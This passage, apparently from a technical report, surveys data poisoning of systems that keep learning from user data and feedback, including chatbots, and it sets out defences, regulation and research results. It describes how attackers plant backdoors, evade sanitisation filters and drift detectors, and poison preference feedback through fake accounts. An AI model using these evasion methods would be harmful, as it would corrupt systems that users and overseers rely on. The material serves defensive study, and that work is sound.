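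These tests are good at catching broad failures. A SpamBayes filter that misclassified a third of legitimate mail would fail almost any reasonable golden dataset. A narrow attack is much easier to miss. Suppose one affects a single request in 100,000:

- A golden dataset of 10,000 random requests has about a 10% chance of including an affected one.
- A dark launch on a million requests would include about ten. If ordinary retraining changes 1% of answers, those ten are hidden among about 10,000 harmless differences. Someone who reviews 200 differences at random has about an 18% chance of seeing even one.
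- A gradual rollout that gives the new version 100,000 requests on its first day would expose about one affected request, and the user might not report it.

A backdoor is even harder to catch, because ordinary traffic may never include its trigger. The attacker can wait until the new version reaches everyone before using the trigger.

Golden examples work better when chosen deliberately than when drawn at random. A malware classifier's developer could include the thousand most popular apps, which would catch the five-file attack on TikTok. The developer of a coding assistant could test whether it writes code that disables security checks. These examples cover only the targets the developer thinks of, so an attacker would do better to target a little-known app or library. The developer also has to keep the examples out of the training data and away from users, or the test becomes easier to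 pass but no more informative.

Small changes can add up across releases. A service that releases a new version every five hours makes about 34 releases a week. If the developer accepts a fall in accuracy of up to 0.2 percentage points each time, accuracy could fall by nearly seven points in a week even if every release passes the test. Comparing each version with a fixed older one as well as its immediate predecessor would reveal the decline. However, the fixed version becomes a worse standard as legitimate data drift away from the data it was trained on.

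Accumulative poisoning exploits the timing of tests in another way, because the prepared model performs almost normally until a later update makes its performance collapse. According to the NSA guidance, developers need to verify and validate a model every time new data or user feedback enters it. These checks would catch the collapse before release, but probably not the earlier preparation.

NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against and cites an impossibility result for defenses against attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs. Passing these tests is therefore good evidence that an update has not damaged the system as a whole, but weak evidence that nobody has poisoned it.

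### Waiting before training

A developer can also hold data for a time before training on them. In the meantime, the service may close fake accounts, and honest users may correct false reports. If the service finds half of the remaining fake accounts every two days, about 9% are left after a week. An attacker who needs 20 accounts to remain open that long must start with about 227, which cost only about $59 in total at the average US price. The delay helps more by making the attacker's operation larger and more visible than by adding to its cost. It does nothing against accounts that the service never identifies.

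Waiting creates a technical problem for reinforcement learning from live use. Jackson and colleagues say that training Composer on reactions to older versions would be harder and would make the model more likely to take a behaviour past the point where it helps. After a week's delay, they would be training on reactions to a version about 34 releases old.

They also expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of each edit. Each reaction should then be more informative. But if the total number of reactions falls, the same number of fake ones will make up a larger share of them.

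The main drawback of all these controls is slower adaptation to real change. In the averaging example, ten consecutive poisoned inputs of 1 move the average 65% of the way from 0 to 1 when the step size is 0.1, but less than 10% when it is 0.01. If the true value changes from 0 to 1, however, the average covers 90% of the distance in 22 inputs with the larger step size and 230 with the smaller one. Both systems treat a coordinated attack and a sudden genuine change the same way because the inputs are the same.

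How much delay is worthwhile depends on what the system does. A film recommender loses little if it learns about new tastes a week late. A spam filter that learns a week late could let a new spam campaign through all week. Its operator could handle urgent cases without retraining the model, for example by having staff block a sender by hand, and still train the model slowly. This requires staff who are available at short notice, and they can make mistakes too.

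### Undoing a poisoned update

The quickest repair is to restore an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to bring back the previous GPT-4o after the sycophantic update. Bursztein recommends preparing for such incidents with a list of whom to call and a way to delay or halt processing while engineers debug the classifier.

Restoring a checkpoint works only if the developer knows which one is clean. If an attack began ten days ago and the developer releases a new version every five hours, 48 versions may contain its effects. Going back to the last clean one also discards what the model learned from legitimate data during those ten days. If nobody knows when the attack began, the developer has to guess or go back much further.

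Good records make a more precise repair possible. The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only ledger that shows where data came from and every change made to them. To support this kind of repair, the ledger also needs to link each example to an account and each model version to its training examples. The developer can then find everything the fake accounts sent, restore the model version that preceded those examples, and retrain it on the remaining data. Keeping these records conflicts to some extent with deleting users' data, and the NSA guidance accepts that organisations may need to delete older material.

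Even complete records may not be enough, because the poisoned model can change the honest data. If an attacker has moved an anomaly detector's centre, the detector will reject some honest requests and not learn from them. Those requests will still be missing if the operator deletes the attacker's points and retrains on the other accepted ones. The operator can avoid this by saving rejected inputs too. The problem is harder to fix in a chatbot, because its users have been reacting to answers from the poisoned version, and nobody can recover how they would have reacted to a clean one.

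Retraining a large model from an early checkpoint may be too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of particular examples from the current parameters, which is called machine unlearning. For some systems this is easy and exact. SpamBayes stores word counts, so subtracting an attack email's words from those counts gives the same filter as if the email had never arrived. In the averaging example, each input's remaining influence shrinks by a tenth at every step, so a developer who knows when a poisoned input arrived can calculate its remaining influence and subtract it.

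A neural network keeps no simple record of what each example contributed. Each gradient depends on the parameters at the time, so an early poisoned example slightly changes every later update. Approximate unlearning tries to get close to the model that retraining without the poisoned examples would produce, without doing that retraining. One method adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the poisoned examples. Another trains further on clean examples in the hope of overwriting the bad behaviour. NIST lists pruning (removing parts of the network), retraining and fine-tuning as ways to repair a model with a known backdoor.

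These methods have two serious limits. First, the developer must identify the poisoned examples, or at least the behaviour they caused, and any it misses will continue to affect the model. Second, it is hard to confirm that the repair worked, because a model may stop giving the wrong answer on the known examples but still give it when the question is worded differently. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean training appeared to remove a backdoor, but later poisoned data could sometimes reactivate it. Comparing the repaired model with one retrained from scratch would show whether the repair worked, but unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining.

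Developers also have to check whether the damage has reached other models, as happened when the goblin habit of OpenAI's models turned up in GPT-5.5. If a company uses one model's outputs to train the next, restoring a checkpoint of the first model does not repair the next one.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act contains a specific duty for "high-risk" systems that keep learning (European Commission, *Article 15*). High-risk systems are those used in certain regulated products or for sensitive purposes such as recruitment. The duty probably doesn't cover ordinary spam filters, film recommenders and coding assistants.

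Paragraph 4 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must design them to remove or minimise the risk that biased outputs will influence their later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that these loops can shift the data a model receives, because the model's own outputs help determine that data. These duties would apply even if nobody attacked the system.

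Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand unauthorised outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it works. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning. The article does not specify a cap, a waiting period or a test. It is also unclear whether the article covers feedback poisoning, because a person who votes through the normal button is authorised to use it. The more natural reading is that permission to vote does not include permission to manipulate the system.

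None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

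For most high-risk systems already in use by the relevant date, the Act will apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A system that retrains may behave very differently after a year of updates even though its developer has not changed the design, so it could arguably remain exempt. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

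In the United States, NIST is still writing its most relevant guidance, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which adapts its general catalogue of security controls to AI. The name dates from October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". An outline that NIST (2026) issued in January covers two systems that learn from outcomes. One predicts when machines need maintenance, and the other screens job applicants and learns from later interviews and hires.

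The outline proposes controls for input validation, trusted sources, approved formats and provenance. NIST describes the list as incomplete, and none of the controls specifically limits how much one account may contribute to training. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. It is also developing a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, describes a January 2026 meeting that gathered comments on the profile's preliminary draft.

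## Detecting poisoned data and training that tolerates it

An attacker with enough accounts can stay within each account's limit, and a narrow attack can pass the tests run before release. A developer can also compare the content of each item with other data and discard what looks wrong, or train in a way that limits how much a few items can change the model.

### Filters that score each example

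Most filters score each training example by how unusual it is and discard those above a threshold. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, examined five scores:

- The distance filter measures how far an example lies from the centre of its class, such as the average spam email.
- The slab filter measures that distance only along the line joining the centres of the two classes.
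- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and measures how badly the model fits the example.
- The nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance to the fifth-closest example.
- The subspace filter finds the main patterns of variation in the data and measures how much of the example lies outside them.

Suppose two numbers describe each email, with the centre of legitimate mail at (0, 0) and the centre of spam at (4, 0). Someone falsely reports an email at (0, 0) as spam, and someone else correctly reports an oddly formatted one at (4, 5). The emails are 4 and 5 units from the spam centre, so a distance filter with a threshold of 4.5 keeps the false report and discards the true one. A slab filter measures distance only along the line between the centres, where the emails are 4 and 0 units from the spam centre. With a threshold of 3, it discards the false report and keeps the true one.

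In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied when such filters protect a linear classifier that updates after every example. They analysed four defences: a limit on the size of an example, labels from someone other than the attacker, the distance filter and the slab filter. They assumed that the attacker knew the defence and wanted to drive the classifier's parameters to a chosen target.

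If a defence excludes every example that pulls the model towards the attacker's target, no number of poisoned examples is enough to reach it. A size limit always lets some of these examples through, because it restricts how hard an example can pull but not in which direction. The attacker then needs roughly the same number of examples each time to halve the remaining distance. The slab filter came closest to excluding them all. In some cases it could keep the attacker from the target while accepting 70% to 80% of honest examples.

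In another set of tests, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream and tried to cause errors throughout. The error rate was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of honest examples, so even a well-chosen threshold can discard a tenth or more of a developer's honest data. A stricter filter discarded too much of what the classifier needed to learn.

The difficulty of the task mattered as well. Wang and colleagues proved this with two artificial tasks in which the only defence was a size limit and the attacker added one poisoned example for every ten honest ones. When each input was a single number and the label was its sign, the attacker could cause errors on at most 10% of honest examples. In the other task, each honest example carried information about only one of 10,000 parameters, whereas a poisoned one could change all of them, and the attacker could almost certainly cause errors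 on at least half of the first million honest examples. Experiments with real data followed the same pattern, with the fewest errors on a simple medical dataset and the most on film reviews.

### Poison that looks normal

Koh and colleagues showed that filters can fail badly against poisoned data designed to get past them. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The same filters stopped earlier attacks, which did not take filtering into account.

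One of their methods was to put many poisoned examples at almost the same point. A nearest-neighbour filter flags isolated examples, but examples in a cluster have each other as close neighbours. The near-copies of TikTok in the label-spoofing experiments had the same effect. When clustering doesn't get past a filter, the attacker searches for the most harmful examples that stay within the filter's threshold.

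An attacker can also evade the loss filter by first choosing "decoy" parameters that fit the training data well but make many errors on new data, then searching for poisoned examples that lead training to those parameters. The resulting model fits the poison well, so the poison's loss is low.

These results seem to conflict with the slab filter's success in the online tests. One likely reason is that Koh and colleagues calculated the filter's centres from data that already contained the poison, whereas Wang and colleagues used a clean starting set. The attackers' goals also differed, since Koh and colleagues' attacker wanted a high error rate and did not need to reach a particular model. A developer who has no clean data should expect results closer to Koh and colleagues'.

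### Training with and without an item

Reject On Negative Impact measures the harm an item does instead of how strange it looks. Nelson and colleagues designed it to protect SpamBayes from the dictionary attack. To check a new email, they drew 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from the existing mail. They trained the filter on the 20 emails with and without the new one, then compared the mistakes on the test emails. They averaged the results over five random draws.

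About 25 of the 50 test emails were legitimate. Adding one dictionary-attack email to the training set made SpamBayes misclassify at least 6.8 more of these legitimate emails on average. An ordinary spam email caused at most 4.4 extra mistakes, so any threshold between the two figures perfectly separated attack emails from ordinary spam. The test covered 120 ordinary spam emails and seven versions of the attack, each tried 15 times. The small training set makes detection easier because a single email makes up nearly 5% of it and so has a visible effect.

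The focused attack escaped detection because few test emails contain the words it targets, such as the names of a rival bidder and its products. Nelson and colleagues note that bids may follow a common template, so adding earlier bids to the test emails might reveal the attack. But the defender would have to guess the target in advance, as with a golden dataset.

The method also checks one item at a time, so it can miss items that are harmful only in combination. With five draws per item, checking a million emails takes five million extra training runs. That is feasible for a filter that counts words in 20 emails, but not for a large neural network.

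### Looking at the user instead of the message

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how an earlier generation of Meta chatbots could learn from helpful members of the public while ignoring "trolls", who give false feedback on purpose. In their main experiment, users labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from the labels.

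Researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They could then remove each label that differed from the model's prediction, every label from users whose labels differed too often, or both.

Checking each user's labels together helps because several disagreements with the model are much stronger evidence of poisoning than one. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and a troll gives false labels 80% of the time. Removing every label the model disagrees with catches 80% of the false labels but also discards 20% of the correct ones. If each user has supplied ten labels, removing users who disagree with the model on at least five catches about 94% of trolls and removes only 3% of honest users, assuming the model's mistakes are independent.

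The table gives the classifier's error rate when half of the users were trolls. With no trolls, it was 4%.

| What the developer removed | Trolls who reversed 80% of their labels | Trolls who sent only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages, marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Disputed labels | 19% | 31% |
| Users with many disputed labels | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the false labels (an ideal) | 8% | 5% |

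In the middle column, removing whole users did worse than removing single labels because it also discarded the correct labels that trolls sometimes gave. Combining the two methods worked best. In the last column, all three filters made the results worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same difficult kind. A developer faces much the same problem when an attacker targets an obscure subject.

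The experiment used only about 200 messages, ten from each user. Ju and colleagues also tried a user-based method on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Considering a user's other messages again helped to identify the bad ones. The method needs several messages from each account, so it conflicts with strict caps on messages per account. If an attacker spreads 100 votes over 100 accounts, the developer has no history to examine for any of them.

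### Medians, trimmed averages and clipping

Other methods leave suspicious items in the data and limit their influence. Suppose five devices in a federated system propose changes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to a parameter. The server could take the mean. To limit the influence of extreme values, it could instead take the median (the middle value), take a trimmed mean, which here drops 1 and 5, or clip any value above 6 to 6 before averaging.

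| Values the server receives | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Clipped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 500 | 102 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 4, 5, 500, 500, 500 | 301.8 | 500 | 335 | 5.4 |

One extreme value moves the mean from 3 to 102 but doesn't change the median. In the third row, the attacker replaces the 1 with a 5, which an honest device might well have sent. This moves the median and trimmed mean further than it moves the ordinary mean. In the last row, the attacker controls most of the values and can set the median to any value, although clipping still limits the damage.

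Using the median can also exclude the influence of honest users whose data differ from most. If four users' data imply no change and a fifth user's data imply a change of 5, the mean is 1 but the median is 0. Ignoring the fifth user is useful if they are an attacker, but not if they are the only person who writes code for an unusual device. In an attack on a rare subject, the attacker may supply most of the relevant data, as in the last row.

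Limits on each update can fail against an attack that builds up over time. Pang and colleagues clipped the gradients in their best-known test of accumulative poisoning, but accuracy still collapsed because the preparatory updates, each within the limit, together left the model fragile. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) proposes detecting this kind of attack from how the model changes during training.

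Another common technique, regularisation, penalises large parameters so that no single example has much effect. Koh and colleagues warn that stronger regularisation can make a model easier to poison, because the model becomes less able to fit the small share of poisoned examples. In gradient-based training, examples that a model cannot fit may keep influencing its parameters.

### Combining a fast learner with a slow one

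Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, tested two defences on a classifier of handwritten digits. In one, the classifier ignored any example if it gave the label a probability below 10%. An attacker who supplied about a tenth of the data raised the rate of confusion between 6s and 9s from 12% to 25% without this defence, but had no visible effect with it.

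This is an easy way to stop crude attacks. But an attacker who knows the threshold can send examples that the classifier gives an 11% chance, and then more extreme ones as the classifier adapts. The rule also discards the honest examples that the classifier would learn most from. If a new scam looks like ordinary mail, the filter will rate it as very likely legitimate, so the rule would discard the first correct reports of spam.

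Their other defence trains two classifiers on the same data, one with a step size of 0.1 and the other with a step size of 0.0001. It then combines their predictions:

prediction = λ × fast prediction + (1 − λ) × slow prediction

A separate set of 200 clean examples determines λ, which can range from 0.08 to 0.92. Before the attack, the fast classifier was more accurate and λ was 0.92. When 17% of the data was poisoned, λ gradually fell to 0.08, so the slow classifier took over. Once the fast classifier recovered, λ rose again.

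In the averaging example, a system combines averages with step sizes of 0.1 and 0.01, and λ is the weight on the first. Ten poisoned inputs of 1 move the combination from 0 to 0.61 when λ is 0.92, but only to 0.14 when λ is 0.08.

The method depends on the examples used to set λ. Collinge and colleagues mention using the most recent training data instead of a clean set, but that data may contain the poison. If nobody updates the clean set, the fast classifier would score worse on the old examples after a legitimate change in the data, because it had adapted to that change.

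### A proved limit for attackers who adapt

A defense that passes tests against known attacks may still fail against a better one. A certificate is a proven limit on the harm that any attack of a given size can do. *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a plain-language summary from the software company ServiceNow, describes certificates by Bose and colleagues that cover an attacker who watches the model and reacts at every update.

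The defender first chooses a function that gives every possible setting of the parameters a score. If θ is the current setting and θ′ the next one, the long-run average harm cannot exceed the largest possible value of

harm(θ) + expected score(θ′) − score(θ)

Over a long period, the rises and falls in the score cancel out, leaving only the average harm. The largest value covers every state the model could be in and every input the attacker could send, so nobody has to predict the attacker's plan.

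Take the system that tracks an average with a step size of 0.1. Honest inputs are 0, and the attacker controls a random 5% of inputs and may send any value *a* up to 2. The harm is θ, and the defender chooses 10θ as the score. The expected next value is 0.9θ + 0.005*a*, so the expression becomes

θ + 10 × (0.9θ + 0.005a) − 10θ = 0.05a

Since *a* is at most 2, the average harm is at most 0.1. An attacker who always sends 2 reaches that limit.

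The bound is looser for real learners. Bose and colleagues searched only among quadratic score functions, and for classifiers they also replaced some conditions with simpler ones. They certified linear classifiers on pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 1s and 7s. The true worst case lies between the harm from the strongest attack they tried and the bound. They plot both but do not state the gap as a number.

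A developer can also use the certificate to choose the step size and the amount of regularisation by minimising a weighted sum of the normal error and the bound. Bose and colleagues chose these settings using other pairs of digits, then tested them on 1s and 7s. Poor settings made the model measurably easier to attack.

ServiceNow says the framework can protect the reward models used in reinforcement learning, but the evidence is the simple linear reward model mentioned earlier, trained on ratings of helpfulness and correctness. The proof also assumes the attacker has the same chance of controlling the input at every step. An attacker who supplied half the inputs during a few quiet hours could push the average in the example towards 1, ten times the certified limit.

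### Guarantees for language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) obtains guarantees against poisoning for language models by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part and having the models vote on every token. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part. If 15 of 20 models vote for one token and five for another, four poisoned examples can at worst change the vote to 11 against nine, so the first token still wins.

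The method can also guarantee that an attacker cannot produce one particular harmful output. Producing that output often takes more poison than merely changing the answer, because the attacker must shift votes to it and not just away from the original answer.

In the largest test, 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model learned from 50,000 examples which software tool to use. For a typical request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the combined system call a different valid tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

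The guarantees were much weaker for preference tuning, the stage in which votes on a chatbot's answers would be used. Ghitu and Wicker tested models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, splitting a set of human preferences among 20 copies of a model. With the best method for combining the copies' votes, the guarantee against one poisoned example covered an average of about eight tokens at the start of an answer. Against nine poisoned examples, it covered about one token. The experiments on chatbot votes described earlier used at least 100 poisoned examples, far more than a guarantee based on 20 copies could cover.

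Voting did better in practice than in the worst case. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preferences to make models mention a chosen company or topic, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model but never more than 6% of the time on the group of 20.

Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee applies to a fixed training set and holds up to a total number of poisoned examples. If a service keeps all its data, an attacker who adds ten poisoned examples a week would pass 249 in 25 weeks. Splitting the data by account instead of by example would express the guarantee as a number of fake accounts, whose price is easier to estimate.

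### When honest change looks like an attack

Most of these methods compare new data with old data or with the current model. But data can also drift away from both without an attack. If an attacker imitates that drift, the comparison cannot distinguish poisoning from ordinary change.

Suppose the system that tracks an average rejects any input more than 0.5 away from the current average. The average starts at 0, and an attacker who controls the inputs sends 0.5, then 0.55, then 0.6 and so on, each time the highest value the system will accept. Each input raises the average by 0.05, so it reaches 1 after 20 inputs. Legitimate data could contain exactly the same numbers, so any rule based only on those numbers must accept both streams or reject both.

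The filter can also reject honest data. If the true value jumps from 0 to 1 overnight, every honest input is too far from the average, so the system rejects them all and stays at 0 indefinitely. Measuring from a fixed centre of 0 would limit the attacker to a shift of 0.5, but would also prevent the system from following any honest change beyond that. The displacement limit for anomaly detectors avoids this dilemma only because it assumes that honest traffic keeps arriving around a stable centre.

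Software that detects drift can even help the attacker. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes detectors that respond to rising errors or changes in the data. After a first warning, the system starts training a new classifier on recent examples. If the change continues, a second signal causes the system to replace the old classifier with the new one. An attacker who triggers both signals can therefore make the system replace a working model with one trained largely on poisoned data.

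Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish single corrupted examples from groups that form a coherent but false pattern. Outlier filters may catch the single examples when there are few of them, but a coherent pattern looks like a real change in the data. An attacker can also use such patterns to contradict a real change as it happens, which slows the system's adaptation.

Korycki and Krawczyk propose a detector based on a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data. A rising reconstruction error signals drift, and a modified training rule reduces the influence of corrupted examples. They report good results against simulated attacks. They also expect genuine drift to become steadily more common in the stream, and attacks to be intermittent and make up a small share of it, but a patient attacker with many accounts would not fit that description.

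An attacker probes the deployed classifier and responds to it, which may help reveal the attack. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), which is mainly about evasion, notes that most drift detectors treat changes in the data as independent of the classifier. If unusual inputs repeatedly gather just inside a filter's threshold, and move when the developer moves the threshold, an attack is more likely than a change in public taste. This pattern takes time to establish, and some honest users also respond to the model.

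### Bringing in information the attacker does not control

A small stream of trusted data can show whether a change in the main stream is real or caused by poisoning. In the averaging example, one reliable measurement would show whether the true value was still 0. A spam filter's operator could have staff label a random sample of mail every week and compare their labels with the users' reports. The sample has to be recent, or real changes in the mail will look like an attack.

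A trusted sample, like a golden dataset, reveals broad damage much better than narrow damage. With 200 examples and a true accuracy of 90%, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about two percentage points. Having staff label the most unusual examples might find narrow attacks sooner, but Korycki and Krawczyk warn that attackers can send odd examples to use up the labelling budget. A sensible operator would label some examples at random and choose others from subjects where a few accounts supply most of the data.

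For some tasks, an automatic check can replace the trusted person. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO can use rewards from fixed rules instead of preference labels from outsiders, which attackers could poison. For example, a coding model's reward might depend on whether its program passes a set of tests. This avoids poisoned labels but doesn't protect the rest of the training data, and no rule can check whether a user found an explanation helpful. Sanderson and colleagues also cite work showing that attackers can still poison such training when untrusted computers generate the model's answers.

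Operators can also check a change against independent sources. If a sender has stopped sending spam, both long-standing users and new accounts should begin to mark its mail as legitimate, and other mail providers should see the change too. If only new accounts do so, the operator has good reason to wait before trusting the change. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting any one source. The chance of corrupting three sources is 0.1% if they are independent, but 10% if two of them copy the third. Agreement can mislead, as it did when a single harmless file made many antivirus engines flag the same app.

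### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Koh and colleagues' results show that a developer can easily overrate a filter by testing it only against old attacks. The attacker in the test should know the filter's score, its threshold and how both change after each update, and should be limited to a realistic number of accounts and examples.

Testing a defense against one strong attack is not enough. When Wang and colleagues adapted an attack by Koh and colleagues to online learning, it had little effect because it ignored the order in which the data arrived. Simpler attacks that accounted for each update got through. A developer who had tried only the adapted attack would have thought even a weak filter was safe.
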